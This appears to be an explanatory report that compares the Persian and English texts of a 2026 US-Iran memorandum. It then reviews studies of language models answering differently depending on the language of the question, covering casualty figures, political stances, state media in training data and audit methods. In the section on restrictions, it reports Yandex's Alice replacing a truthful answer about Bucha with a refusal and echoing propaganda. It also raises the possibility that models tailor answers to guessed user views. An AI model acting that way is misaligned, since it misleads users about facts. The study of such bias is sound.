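| Future administration of the Strait of Hormuz | Iran holds a dialogue with Oman, in discussion with other Gulf states | Iran holds discussions with Oman and consults other Gulf states |
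| Nuclear weapons | Iran will not "procure or develop" them | Iran will not "produce or acquire" them |
| Exports covered by sanctions waivers | Crude oil and "petroleum products" | Crude oil and "petrochemical products" |

The Lebanon and Oman differences are small enough that translation alone could explain them. Xinhua's *Iran's official news agency releases full text of US-Iran MoU* (2026) also uses "guarantee" for Lebanon, so the Persian verb is probably strong, but "ensure" is strong too. Iranian media did not try to change the English on this point. The English text that Newsquawk's *Tasnim reports the full text of the English version* attributes to Tasnim, a semi-official Iranian agency, also has "ensuring".

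The shipping clause is more worrying. In the English text, ship traffic depends on how much Iran has actually restored, which outsiders could measure by counting ships. The Persian text might let Iran decide the number, if "as determined by" is a good translation. A checker should get a second translation of that clause before concluding that the texts conflict, because the English sentence is awkward and i24NEWS had already misreported parts of the American text.

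The wording of the nuclear clause could also matter. "Procure" and "acquire" mean nearly the same thing, but "develop" is broader than "produce". A country that designs and tests parts of a bomb without building one is developing a weapon but not producing one. An Iranian official who wanted to defend such research might prefer the Persian version, if its verb is really as narrow as "produce".

The difference over exports had little practical effect. On 22 June the US Treasury issued a licence covering crude oil, petroleum products *and* petrochemical products, according to International Law and Security Forum's *Five Key Legal Questions About the June 2026 U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding*.

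IRNA also published the memorandum under a hostile title about ending the war "imposed" on Iran by the United States and "the Zionist regime". According to The Jordan Times' *Pezeshkian publishes Iran’s copy of reported US agreement*, Pezeshkian's signed copy has a neutral title that just names Iran and the United States, so IRNA may have written its own title for readers at home. The English copy in NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026) names Iran first in several clauses where the official's version names the United States first. The difference is unlikely to mean anything, because countries often put themselves first in their own copy of an agreement.

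Anadolu concluded that the two versions largely agree, despite differences in wording and emphasis. They agree even more closely than its article suggests, because most of the additions it found in the Persian version are also in the English.

### What a second signed text can and cannot prevent

Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives a treaty's two authenticated texts equal authority unless the parties agree that one prevails. Interpreters presume that the terms mean the same in both. If the texts still seem to differ in meaning after interpreters consider the context and negotiations, they look for the meaning that best reconciles them, given the treaty's purpose.

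None of the memorandum's 14 clauses mentions languages, so it doesn't give either text priority. Baghaei called the Persian text fully valid "from our perspective", which describes only Iran's view, although Trump appears to have signed that text, which supports Baghaei's claim. It isn't clear whether the treaty rule applies. According to Lawfare, such memoranda are generally not legally binding. The International Law and Security Forum's article describes this one as ambiguous because it uses words such as "undertakes" that suggest a binding commitment but lacks the usual closing rules, including a way to settle disputes.

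If both governments had signed a ten-point plan in Persian and English, they would have prevented much of April's confusion. Anyone who read both languages could have checked whether the plan included enrichment, and neither government could have issued a different text later and called it the agreement. Signing also gives each side a reason to have its translators compare the versions before its leaders commit.

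Two signed versions of an agreement can still conflict. In 1889 Italy and Ethiopia signed the Treaty of Wuchale in Italian and Amharic. The Italian text required Ethiopia to conduct its foreign relations through Italy, while the Amharic text only allowed it to. Italy claimed a protectorate. Emperor Menelik II had good grounds in the Amharic text for rejecting the claim, but Italy did not accept his position, and the two countries went to war in 1895.

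Having the text in two languages also doesn't clarify a promise that is equally vague in both. The memorandum says that the United States will make Iran's frozen funds available "upon the implementation of this MoU", under procedures the two sides would agree on later. Some Iranian media expected money quickly. Iran International's *Persian text of Iran-US memorandum also signed by both sides* (2026) reports that American officials said on the day of the signing that Iran would get nothing automatically. Rajanews, a hard-line Iranian outlet, also complained that the text did not make clear whether or how Iran would get the funds. A bad translation did not cause this uncertainty, since both Rajanews, which criticized the deal, and the American officials who defended it had noticed it.

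The dispute over Lebanon shows this even better, because two parts of the American government disagreed about the same English text. The memorandum ended military operations "on all fronts, including in Lebanon", where Israel was fighting Hezbollah, an armed group that Iran supports. *THE US-IRAN MOU* (Qureshi, Webster and Al Ahmadani, 2026) reports that Iran treated full implementation of this clause as essential to a final agreement. The White House understood the clause in the same way, but the State Department and Secretary of State Marco Rubio indicated that the fighting in Lebanon was separate from the American-Iranian peace process. Israel had not signed the memorandum, and Netanyahu said it was not bound by it.

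On 24 June, Baghaei accused American officials of giving interpretations "completely in contradiction" with the memorandum, according to China Daily's *Iran slams US for contradicting MoU text* (2026). He objected to their remarks on ending the war but did not say they had mistranslated anything. The other public disputes do not seem to have depended on differences between the Persian and the English either.

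Some commitments were not in the signed texts. Vance spoke of "gentlemen's agreements" with Iran, some written and some oral, and the American envoy Steve Witkoff reportedly mentioned a side letter inviting international inspectors to Iran's nuclear sites. The two sides soon disagreed about inspections. Davenport (2026) reports in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* that Vance said talks on inspections would take place that week, while Iran's deputy foreign minister said there was no plan for access to the bombed sites. Outsiders had not seen the side letter, so they could not check either statement against it.

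Baghaei had also argued that the presidents' signatures would raise the penalty for breaking the memorandum. This is Fearon's idea of audience costs, and the penalty was evidently too low to prevent a breach. The United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in late June and retaliated. American military action resumed on 7 July, 20 days after the signing, and four days later Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared the strait closed. In September an Iranian official said that efforts to revive the memorandum were under way and that Tehran expected the other side to honour its commitments, according to Dunya News' *Iran says efforts underway for revival of Islamabad memorandum with US* (2026).

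## Language models asked about a dispute in the languages of its two sides

The memorandum between Iran and the United States had two signed texts to compare. To compare a language model's answers, researchers first have to ask it about a conflict in both sides' languages. They mostly find that the answers lean towards the side whose language they used, but how far depends heavily on the dispute, the model and the kind of question.

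### Death tolls in Hebrew and Arabic, Turkish and Kurdish

An early test used casualty figures, which are easier to compare across languages than opinions. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2024) questioned GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, about 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds, drawn at random from a database of violent events. Each question gave the date and place of a strike and asked how many people it had killed. They asked each question 50 times in each language, using Hebrew and Arabic for the Israeli strikes and Turkish and Kurdish for the Turkish ones.

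On average, the estimates were 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish, with an uncertainty of 11 or 12 percentage points. GPT-3.5 was also more likely to deny that a strike had happened, or to describe a different event, when asked in the attacker's language. It did so about seven times as often in Hebrew as in Arabic, and sometimes in Turkish but never in Kurdish. Some Turkish answers described 13 dead Turks in a cave, apparently the captives whom the Kurdish militant group PKK killed in 2021.

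When the researchers asked what had happened in each strike, the Arabic answers also mentioned child deaths six times as often as the Hebrew ones. The word "terrorist" was more than six times as common in the Hebrew answers.

GPT-3.5's death tolls for the Israeli strikes were much too high in both languages, and the Arabic figures were further from the truth than the Hebrew ones. Steinert and Kazenwadel looked up Arabic news reports from the days after each strike and found that their tolls matched the database. The Arabic press had not exaggerated these tolls, so the errors came at least partly from the model. It had probably mixed up the strikes with deadlier, better-known attacks, or given running totals for a whole war.

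A smaller check on GPT-4, with ten strikes from each conflict, found the same pattern. Both models are now old, and newer ones can often look up a strike online, which should reduce errors from relying on training data. But a model that searches only in the user's language may still find reports from just one side.

### Reversals on 18 of 49 questions

*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, the January 2026 audit that asked about the Aegean islands in Turkish and Greek, tested which side nine models take on 24 issues. The models reversed their stance between the two languages in 36.7% of cases.

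That percentage covers much less than nine models and 24 issues. Two of the models could not answer the translated questions, and only seven issues involved countries with different languages. This leaves 7 × 7 = 49 cases, and

$$\frac{18}{49} \approx 36.7\%.$$

The total of 525 translated answers confirms this. Each of the seven models gave 75 answers, 42 on the seven issues with two languages and 33 on another 11 issues with one language. Each issue had three wordings per language.

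The 18 reversals were spread unevenly across the disputes. All seven models said Ukraine was the justified side in the war with Russia, whether asked in Ukrainian or Russian. On the Aegean islands, by contrast, GPT-4o-mini supported Greece when asked in Greek and Turkey when asked in Turkish. Language seems to matter more where a model has no firm position. On Kashmir, which India and Pakistan both claim, six of the seven models had already given inconsistent answers to three English wordings of the question.

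The result for Russian is less reliable than it looks, because machine translation changed one question from which side was justified in the war to which side "came forward" in it. The questions about disputes also typically offered only the two countries as answers, so a model with no preference had to pick one. This probably produced more reversals than an ordinary conversation would.

Even so, language was a strong influence compared with the other things the researchers tried. Across the seven models, translating the question changed 30 of the stances they had taken in English. Adding a short argument for the opposite side changed 27, although the researchers tried this on all 24 issues and translated only 18. Translation had an advantage on the two-language issues because a change in either language counted. GPT-5 changed its stance on three issues after translation, Grok-3-mini on one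 and DeepSeek on seven.

### One Ukrainian document, two analyses

A model answering from memory may draw on different information in different languages. In *The Language You Ask In*, Smirnov (2026) avoided much of this problem by giving ChatGPT 5.2 a document to analyse. The document was a list of "red lines" for Volodymyr Zelensky, which dozens of Ukrainian civil society groups published in May 2019, just after he became president of Ukraine. For example, the groups warned him against negotiating separately with Russia or delaying Ukraine's integration with NATO and the EU.

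Smirnov held two conversations with the model, writing only in Russian in one and only in Ukrainian in the other. In both, he supplied the English version of the document and asked the model to translate it, explain its political meaning and describe the people who had signed it.

The two analyses agreed on most facts, including what kinds of groups had signed and that the document addressed foreigners as well as Ukrainians, but they judged the signatories differently. The Russian analysis called them a "quasi-elite" engaged in "ideological supervision" that replaced the people's mandate with their own. The Ukrainian one called them a "professionalized pro-Western civic elite" and described their statement as "normative restraint of power from below". The analyses don't contradict each other, but their tone differs greatly. A reader would probably conclude from the Russian analysis that the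 groups were undermining democracy, and from the Ukrainian one that they were taking part in it.

Smirnov argues that the Russian answer echoed Russian state media, which often portray Ukrainian activists as unelected agents of the West. The answer does resemble that coverage, but people can criticize the document without repeating Moscow's view. Zelensky had just won 73% of the vote, and Smirnov himself quotes analysts at the European Council on Foreign Relations who wrote that the groups had "forbidden" the president to cross their lines.

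The bigger weakness is that there was only one conversation in each language. ChatGPT words its answers differently each time, so a second Russian conversation might have been milder. The model also translated the document before analysing it, and a loaded word in the translation could have influenced the whole analysis. Twenty conversations in each language, half without the translation step, would show how much of the contrast is due to language.

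### American and Chinese issues

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, used far more questions. They collected about 13,400 news articles, grouped them by subject and selected 60 issues, 30 about China from American news and 30 about the United States from Chinese news. They then gave four models 36,000 prompts each, asking for letters, reports, stories and other texts about each issue in English and Chinese. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each text was favourable, neutral or critical. Its labels agreed well with those of human readers on a sample of 500.

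Subtracting the percentage of critical texts from the percentage of favourable ones gives a simple measure of each model's leaning:

| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | −22 | +13 | +12 | +19 |
| Llama-3.3 (US) | −28 | −11 | +3 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | −18 | +23 | −6 | −14 |
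| Qwen-3 (China) | −14 | +28 | −6 | −16 |

All four models wrote more favourably about the China issues in Chinese, and three of them went from mostly critical to mostly favourable. Neutral texts were still the largest group in both languages, so many users would not have noticed a difference.

Lim and Röttger conclude that Chinese prompts favour China and disfavour the United States. The totals support the second claim only for the Chinese models, since the American models wrote slightly more favourably about the US issues in Chinese. But those issues are hard to interpret because they include panda diplomacy and cooperation between China and Russia against the United States, and a favourable text about either isn't really praise for the United States.

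Some of the gap on China may also come from how the issues were translated. "Xi Jinping's approach to governance", one of the issues with the largest differences, was translated as *zhiguo zhi dao*. The Chinese phrase means roughly "the way of governing a country" and sounds more respectful than the English.

Overall, the language of the prompt made slightly more difference than the developer's country. Language mattered most for subjects such as Xi's leadership and China's handling of COVID-19. The developer's country mattered more than language for some American subjects, including economic policy and natural disasters.

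*Red AI?* (2023) found the same pattern in GPT-3.5, which was equally critical of the United States in both languages but much less critical of China in Chinese. Newer models still show it. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), in a revised version that includes GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3, tested seven subjects of dispute between the two countries. Language explained 11.6% of the variation in the models' average answers, nearly as much as the developer's country (12.0%) or the subject (12.1%). More than half of the variation came from none of these, so language alone would not predict a particular answer very well.

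### A study that found little difference

Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, tested four models in English, Russian, French and Chinese and reported "only marginal differences" between the languages. They wrote neutral descriptions of 109 historical events, each with two short statements giving the views of two countries involved. The countries were the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union. The models had to say which view was correct, or that both or neither were.

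The tables show some larger differences between languages. For 14 events between the United States and China, GPT-4o-mini chose the American view 11 times in English and 8 times in Chinese. The Russian model GigaChat-Max went from 10 to 7. But Qwen2.5 rose from 4 to 7, and Llama 4 Maverick from 4 to 6, so the four models' average share of American choices was almost the same in English (52%) and Chinese (50%). With so few events, differences of two or three could easily be due to chance. The results are good evidence against a consistent lean towards the user's side in this test, but weaker evidence that language made no difference to individual models.

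The multiple-choice format probably explains much of the disagreement with Lim and Röttger. Salnikov and colleagues gave the model both countries' views, so it did not have to recall either. A model asked for a report on Tibet has to choose the facts and arguments itself, and its choices can differ between languages. Multiple-choice answers also leave out tone, where Smirnov found the difference. And in many of the combinations, the language belonged to neither side, such as French questions about a dispute between China and the Soviet Union.

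The choice of models also matters. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs*, a study of the Russia-Ukraine war that used only English prompts, found that each model had a stable leaning. An audit of four models could therefore get a different result from an audit of four others, even with identical questions. The best way to settle how much the format matters would be to test the same models on the same events in both multiple choice and free writing.

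### What each side has written

One likely cause is that the two sides of a conflict write different things about it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles, gives Crimea as an example. In English, Russian outlets write that the peninsula "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian outlets write that Russia "annexed" it.

Russian and Ukrainian outlets also cover different subjects. Among the collection's facts in Russian and Ukrainian, Russian outlets supplied 96% of those about the bridge that Russia built to Crimea, while Ukrainian outlets supplied 68% of those about the Mejlis, a body that represents the Crimean Tatars. A model could repeat each side's coverage accurately and still tell Russian and Ukrainian users about different subjects.

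Omissions of this kind probably explain many of the strikes that GPT-3.5 denied. Steinert and Kazenwadel found a Turkish news report with a death toll for only one of their 50 Turkish strikes. A model trained on little or no Turkish text about a strike might well deny that it happened.

Chinese is especially useful for this kind of test because it has two scripts. Mainland China uses simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use traditional ones. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that switching from simplified to traditional characters halved the share of DeepSeek-R1's answers that were biased against the United States, and switching to English almost eliminated such answers. A question can be nearly identical in the two scripts, so bad translation is unlikely to explain the difference between them. But OpenAI's o3-mini-high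 showed no such bias in either script, so differences between the text written in each script can't be the whole explanation.

### State media in the training data

Some governments have far more influence than others over what people write in their language. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced that influence from Chinese newspapers to the answers of commercial chatbots. Their paper has the best evidence so far for any of the proposed causes, because it includes an experiment that changed a model's training data.

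The researchers began with about 730,000 Chinese articles that the state had scripted or selected, and searched for matching passages in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the collection's Chinese-language documents and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other websites had copied the text. A developer who blocked all of those sites would still collect most of the matching documents.

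Companies do not publish their models' training data, so the researchers looked for traces of state media in the models themselves. They gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web.

The researchers took Llama 2, an open model trained on little Chinese text, and further trained copies of it on different Chinese texts. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, a copy gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary web text had weaker effects. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, as did a copy trained on web text. A copy trained on the same amount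 of scripted news, 64,000 articles, answered that China was a democracy.

The effect was strongest in Chinese and weaker in languages with a different script, as one would expect if text in a language mainly influences answers in that language. But a few thousand articles at the end of training may affect a small model much more than the same articles mixed into the enormous training data of a commercial one. The researchers acknowledge they don't know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training.

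Their tests of commercial models fit the same explanation. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing which came from a Chinese prompt. They judged the Chinese one more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, and about half the time when the question wasn't about China. These percentages measure how often the answers differed in that direction, but not by how much.

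In a wider test, the researchers asked models about 37 countries, each home to more than 70% of the speakers of its language. Where the press was less free, models were more likely to favour the government in the local language than in English. Messing, one of the paper's authors, later repeated this with newer models and found a very strong correlation (−0.89) between press freedom and pro-government answers. Every newer model he tested was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese.

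The correlation has another possible explanation. Much of the English text about a country like Turkmenistan comes from foreign critics, so the gap may exist partly because the English answers are unusually harsh. The results held when the researchers compared the local language with Spanish or Chinese instead of English, but most Spanish text about Turkmenistan is also written by foreigners.

Chinese prompts affect answers about other countries too. Waight and colleagues found that several models were more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 39 questions about the leader of each of 197 countries. The models favoured authoritarian leaders more in Mandarin than in English. This could be because Chinese state media cover Beijing's partners favourably, or because of a more general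 difference in how people write about leaders in the two languages.

### Restrictions and guesses about the user

Some developers clearly also decide what their models may say. According to the European Leadership Network's *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, Alice, the assistant of the Russian company Yandex, wrote a truthful answer about the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha and then replaced it with a refusal. Alice evidently had the information, so missing training data cannot explain the refusal. Alice endorsed Russian propaganda in 86% of its Russian answers and refused to answer 86% of the same questions in English.

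In the same test, DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian but used the Kremlin's terms in 29% of its Russian answers. For example, the Kyiv Independent reports that DeepSeek called Ukraine's 2014 revolution a "coup". These percentages may rest on very few questions, since 86% is six out of seven and 29% is two out of seven. A Chinese company also seems to have little reason to impose Russian vocabulary only on Russian speakers, so DeepSeek's answers more likely reflect the Russian text it was trained on.

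Restrictions are a more plausible explanation for DeepSeek's answers on China. It took the government's side on all five English-language questions about China in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, while the other models mostly opposed the government. Messing found that a newer version, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was the most favourable to China of nine models in both languages. Lim and Röttger's figures suggest that language matters too. On China issues, DeepSeek-V3 refused 0.5% of requests in English and 3.7% in Chinese, and Qwen-3 refused 1.7% and 5.3%. The refusal rates of the two American models hardly changed.

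Restrictions can't easily explain why American models give answers more favorable to Beijing when asked in Chinese, because their developers have no obvious reason to want that. Training data is a better explanation.

A model might also take the user's language as a clue to the user's opinions and adjust its answers to please the user. Salnikov and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about 14 disputes between China and the United States. It chose the Chinese view for three when asked in English, six when asked in Chinese, and 13 when told in English to answer as a Chinese patriot. The model could therefore take the Chinese side in English, and asking in Chinese did not make it answer as if the user were a patriot. But a user's language is at most a hint, much weaker than an explicit instruction, so the comparison doesn't rule out a smaller effect of trying to please the user.

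*Same violence, different answer* (2026) tried to test the idea with questions from women about controlling partners. It argues that a model guessing a woman's culture from her language should treat Hebrew and Arabic alike, because they are related languages from the same region. But the Hebrew answers were among the most protective and the Arabic answers were among the least, which did less to counter women's self-blame, for instance. The paper suggests that Hebrew benefits more than Arabic does from safety training in English. This may be right, but a model could just as easily associate Hebrew and Arabic speakers with very different cultures.

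A more informative test would separate the language of the question from the user's nationality. Researchers could ask about the Aegean islands in English while saying the user is Turkish, then in Turkish while saying the user is Greek. If the answers followed the stated nationality, the model would be adjusting to the user, but if they followed the language, the training text would be the more likely cause.

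### When answers should differ

Some differences between a model's answers in different languages are useful. Someone who asks in Greek which emergency number to call, or how much notice a tenant must give, probably wants the answer for Greece. Customs vary too, so advice on what to bring to a funeral should differ between Japanese and Portuguese.

Language is a poor guide to where someone lives, let alone to what they believe. Arabic is an official language in more than 20 countries with different laws, and millions of Russian speakers live in Ukraine, Israel and the United States. When an answer depends on the user's country, a model can ask which country it is or state its assumption. The user can then correct a mistake, which they can't do if the model has silently guessed their political opinion.

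Changing a death toll is much harder to justify, because an airstrike killed the same number of people whatever language someone asks in. If the real number is unknown and the two sides publish different ones, a model can give everyone both figures and their sources. The University of Zurich quotes Steinert's warning that models in search engines could reinforce different perceptions on each side of a language divide. Most chatbot users have no way to notice that the language has affected a number, whereas readers of a partisan newspaper often know its politics.

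In a border dispute, it is normal for a model to use the local name for a disputed island in each language, much as a leader uses familiar terms at home. But a model that tells Greeks that Greece is right and Turks that Turkey is right contradicts itself, and both groups would object if they compared the answers. It can avoid this by explaining in both languages what each government claims, the terms of the treaties and what other countries recognise.

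The European Leadership Network objects that this kind of balance can go too far, because presenting an established fact as one "perspective" among several creates doubt where the evidence is clear and doesn't make a model neutral. Smirnov, by contrast, assumes that no neutral political analysis exists to measure the answers against. The two positions can be reconciled by separating questions of fact from questions of judgement. Whether Russian troops killed civilians in Bucha is a question of fact, and the answer should be the same in Russian and Ukrainian. On a question of judgement, such as whether activists should set red lines for an elected president, a model may reasonably describe several views, but it has no good reason to give Russian speakers one view and Ukrainian speakers another.

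Waight and colleagues suggest that companies might make the answers match by secretly translating every question into one language before answering, or by training the differences away. They warn that this would remove only a visible symptom, because state media would still influence the shared answer. If the shared language were English, translation would also spread whatever is wrong or missing in English to users of other languages. A developer who aimed only for consistency could end up with a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro, which already favours China in both languages. Steinert and Kazenwadel's study of airstrikes shows the same problem with facts. If GPT-3.5 had given its Arabic death tolls in Hebrew as well, its answers would have matched, but more of them would have been wrong.

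## Separating a changed answer from a changed question in tests of language models

When a language model supports Greece if asked in Greek and Turkey if asked in Turkish, the language is only one possible reason. The translated question may mean something slightly different, or the model might have changed its answer even if asked again in the same language.

Run-to-run variation alone can produce a lot of apparent differences. A chatbot picks each word partly at random, favouring the likelier ones, and a setting called temperature controls how much randomness it allows. Suppose a model agrees with a statement 60% of the time and disagrees 40% of the time, in English and French alike. A tester who asks once in each language will get opposite answers with probability

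$$2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.48.$$

Nearly half of such statements would seem to depend on the language, although none does. Asking each question several times solves this problem.

Repeating a question doesn't correct for a loaded translation, because the same loaded word appears each time. If a translator turns "people on benefits" into the French *les assistés*, which sounds contemptuous, the model will respond to an insult that the English did not contain. A good cross-language audit therefore has to vary the wording as well as repeat the questions.

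### How a questionnaire becomes a shift

Levy Yeyati and colleagues designed their audit to address both problems. They used the Political Compass, an online questionnaire with 62 statements on subjects such as globalisation, religion and sex. Respondents choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Eighteen statements count towards an economic score, from −10 (left) to +10 (right), 43 count towards a social score, from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian), and one counts towards neither.

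The researchers gave the official English, Spanish and French versions of the questionnaire to five models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, the Chinese model Qwen-2.5, and the French model Mistral Large. They sent each statement separately, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones, and ran the questionnaire four times. That made 3,720 questions (5 models × 3 languages × 62 statements × 4 runs), and all but nine produced a usable answer.

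Each answer earns a certain number of points. Let $\bar w_q$ be the average points for statement $q$ over the four runs. The economic shift from English to French is then

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{q=1}^{18}\left(\bar w_q^{\text{French}} - \bar w_q^{\text{English}}\right).$$

Dividing by 8 puts the total on the questionnaire's scale. The scoring rule also adds 0.38 to every economic score, but subtracting one score from another cancels this out.

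GPT-5.2's points add up to about −48.75 in English and −62.5 in French, which gives economic scores of −5.714 and −7.433. Dividing the −13.75-point difference by 8 gives the shift in score, −1.719, so the model looks further left in French.

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked out the Political Compass's scoring rule by submitting 372 sets of random answers. They found that changing one economic answer from one extreme to the other moves the score by 1.11 points on average. GPT-5.2's shift is therefore about as large as the effect of completely reversing one or two of the 18 economic answers, or of changing many of them slightly.

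### Chance, a few odd statements or one translator

Levy Yeyati and colleagues first compared the shift with run-to-run variation. They calculated GPT-5.2's shift separately for each of the four runs, and the four values had a standard deviation of 0.44. The reported shift is their average, so its chance error is about half that, 0.22. Four runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but the shift is nearly eight times the error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

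They then checked whether a few statements were responsible for the shift. A computer made 10,000 lists, each by drawing 18 times at random from the 18 economic statements and putting each statement back after drawing it, so that some lists contained a statement three times and others left it out. It then recalculated the shift for each list. If one or two odd statements had caused the whole shift, it would have vanished from the many lists that omitted them. For GPT-5.2, the middle 95% of the results ran from −3.13 to −0.50, all below zero. The shift therefore counts as robust here, which requires only that the middle 90% of results be on one side of zero. But the range is wide, so the size of the shift depends a good deal on which statements the questionnaire includes.

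To check the translation, the researchers used DeepL to retranslate the English questionnaire into Spanish and French. In Spanish, 55 of the 62 statements differed from the official version. With the new translation, GPT-5.2's economic shift in French hardly changed, at −1.625.

Mistral Large's economic shift in Spanish was also −1.719 with the official questionnaire, but it shrank to −1.188 with the new translation and was no longer robust.

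| Economic shift from English | GPT-5.2 in French | Mistral Large in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Official translation | −1.72 | −1.72 |
| Standard deviation across four runs | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Middle 95% of resampled lists | −3.13 to −0.50 | −2.94 to −0.66 |
| New translation | −1.63 | −1.19 |
| Middle 95% with the new translation | −2.94 to −0.59 | −3.13 to +1.06 |
| Both languages reworded | −3.06 | −1.56 |

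Mistral Large's answers varied less between runs than GPT-5.2's, and this remained true with the new translation. Asking Mistral Large another hundred times would therefore not have revealed that the shift now depended on a few statements.

For the table's last row, the researchers had DeepL translate each version into German and back, which changed the wording but kept the language. Mistral Large's shift became robust again. The model also leaned left in Spanish on a different questionnaire, the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test. So it probably gives more left-wing economic answers in Spanish, though how much more is uncertain.

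More worryingly, rewording also moved the English economic scores of four of the five models to the right by 0.9 to 2.5 points, about as much as switching GPT-5.2 from English to French. The researchers collected these answers in a separate session, so the wording may not be the only cause. But anyone who compares a single English version with a single French one could easily mistake an effect of wording for an effect of language. After the rewording, four models were robustly further left on economics in Spanish than in English, up from one before, most likely because their English scores had moved.

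Testing five models on two scores in three pairs of languages gave 30 shifts, 13 of which were robust with the official questionnaires. Twelve of these remained robust with the new translation, each in the same direction as before, and six others became robust. This is good evidence that the official translators did not create the differences. It is weaker evidence about current models, because five of the original 13 robust shifts came from GPT-3.5, an old model. GPT-3.5 moved almost five points to the right in French while GPT-5.2 moved to the left, so French does not move all models in the same political direction.

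A second translation can't rule out every problem with the first, because both have to use the same language's political vocabulary. The French word *libéral*, for instance, usually suggests free markets, while "liberal" in American English suggests the left. Two French translations can therefore differ from the English in the same way even when neither contains a mistake.

### Why the score is not a model's true politics

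Every model in the study is on the economic left in all three languages, and 14 of the 15 combinations of model and language are on the libertarian side. Switching from English to Spanish moves a model's position by about a tenth of the full range of scores in the study.

The order of the models is much less stable. Five models form ten pairs, and four or five of these swap places between English and Spanish or French. Shuffling the models at random would swap five on average, so the English ranking is almost no help in predicting the ranking in the other two languages. The swaps are less serious because several models were nearly tied in English. The three OpenAI models' economic scores, for example, were within 0.07 points of each other.

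Levy Yeyati and colleagues decline to say which score shows a model's "true" politics. They argue that the score depends on the language, the translation and the questionnaire as well as the model, and that no combination is more genuine than the others. Researchers usually use English, but mainly because most of them work in it.

In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, models that filled in a German-language questionnaire for Swiss voters agreed most with left-wing parties. When the same models were asked to vote on actual Swiss referendums, most were closest to parties of the centre and centre-right. Grok and Mistral Large rejected more than 80% of the proposals, with similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. Someone who had seen only the questionnaire would have called these models left-wing, though their votes alone might have made them seem cautious.

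A score can look political even when the model's answers don't depend on what the questions say. Debevc and colleagues point out that a model that always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", would score about 0 on economics and +4.36 on the social scale, which looks clearly authoritarian. A model that answered at random would land near the middle on average and could look moderate. If a model answers in these ways more often in a language it knows less well, its score in that language will change for non-political reasons.

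Debevc and colleagues tried to average out such habits. They tested eight open models in 14 languages, using 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer labels and answer order. Language typically moved the scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points. When they told a model to answer as a left-wing libertarian, for example, its scores fell in roughly the same area in every language. They conclude that language makes the measurement drift, and that the models do not have a separate political outlook for each language. That seems right for these models, although a typical drift of under a point doesn't rule out larger shifts in particular cases, such as GPT-5.2's in French.

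The differences between languages can matter even if we make no claim about a model's true politics. GPT-5.2 tends to give more left-wing answers to users who ask in French than to those who ask in English, at least on this questionnaire.

### Five Western languages with few differences

Other researchers have found much smaller differences between languages. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) tested models on 239 statements from voting advice applications, which are online quizzes that match voters with parties. They started with 15 models and dropped nine whose answers changed too easily with the wording. The remaining six showed no significant overall difference between their answers in English and those in German, French, Spanish or Italian. The clearest exception was environmental protection, which the models favoured more in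 German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

Similar answers in five languages could be a coincidence, so the researchers also tried to change the answers in one language. They trained copies of two small models, Phi-3.5 and Llama-3.1-8B, on English statements from party manifestos, rewarding left-wing answers in some copies and right-wing answers in others. The answers moved by nearly the same amount in all five languages. If the models' political leanings were separate for each language, only the English answers should have moved.

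Weeber and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-3.5, the model with the largest shifts in Levy Yeyati and colleagues' audit. At most, it showed significant differences between languages on individual issues, not a general swing to the right in French. The two versions may not be identical, because developers update models under the same name. But differences in method could also explain much of the contrast. Weeber and colleagues averaged results over many wordings of the task and 239 statements, so a few odd answers had little influence. The economic score on the Political Compass depends on only 18 statements, each with a single wording.

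The results also depend on which languages are tested. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave the official Political Compass test to seven open models in 14 languages. For the larger of two Aya-Expanse models, social scores differed significantly in 53 of the 91 language pairs, and economic scores in 44. Larger models generally looked more left-wing and libertarian, but not always in Slovenian, Turkish, Polish or Persian. Weeber and colleagues tested none of these four languages.

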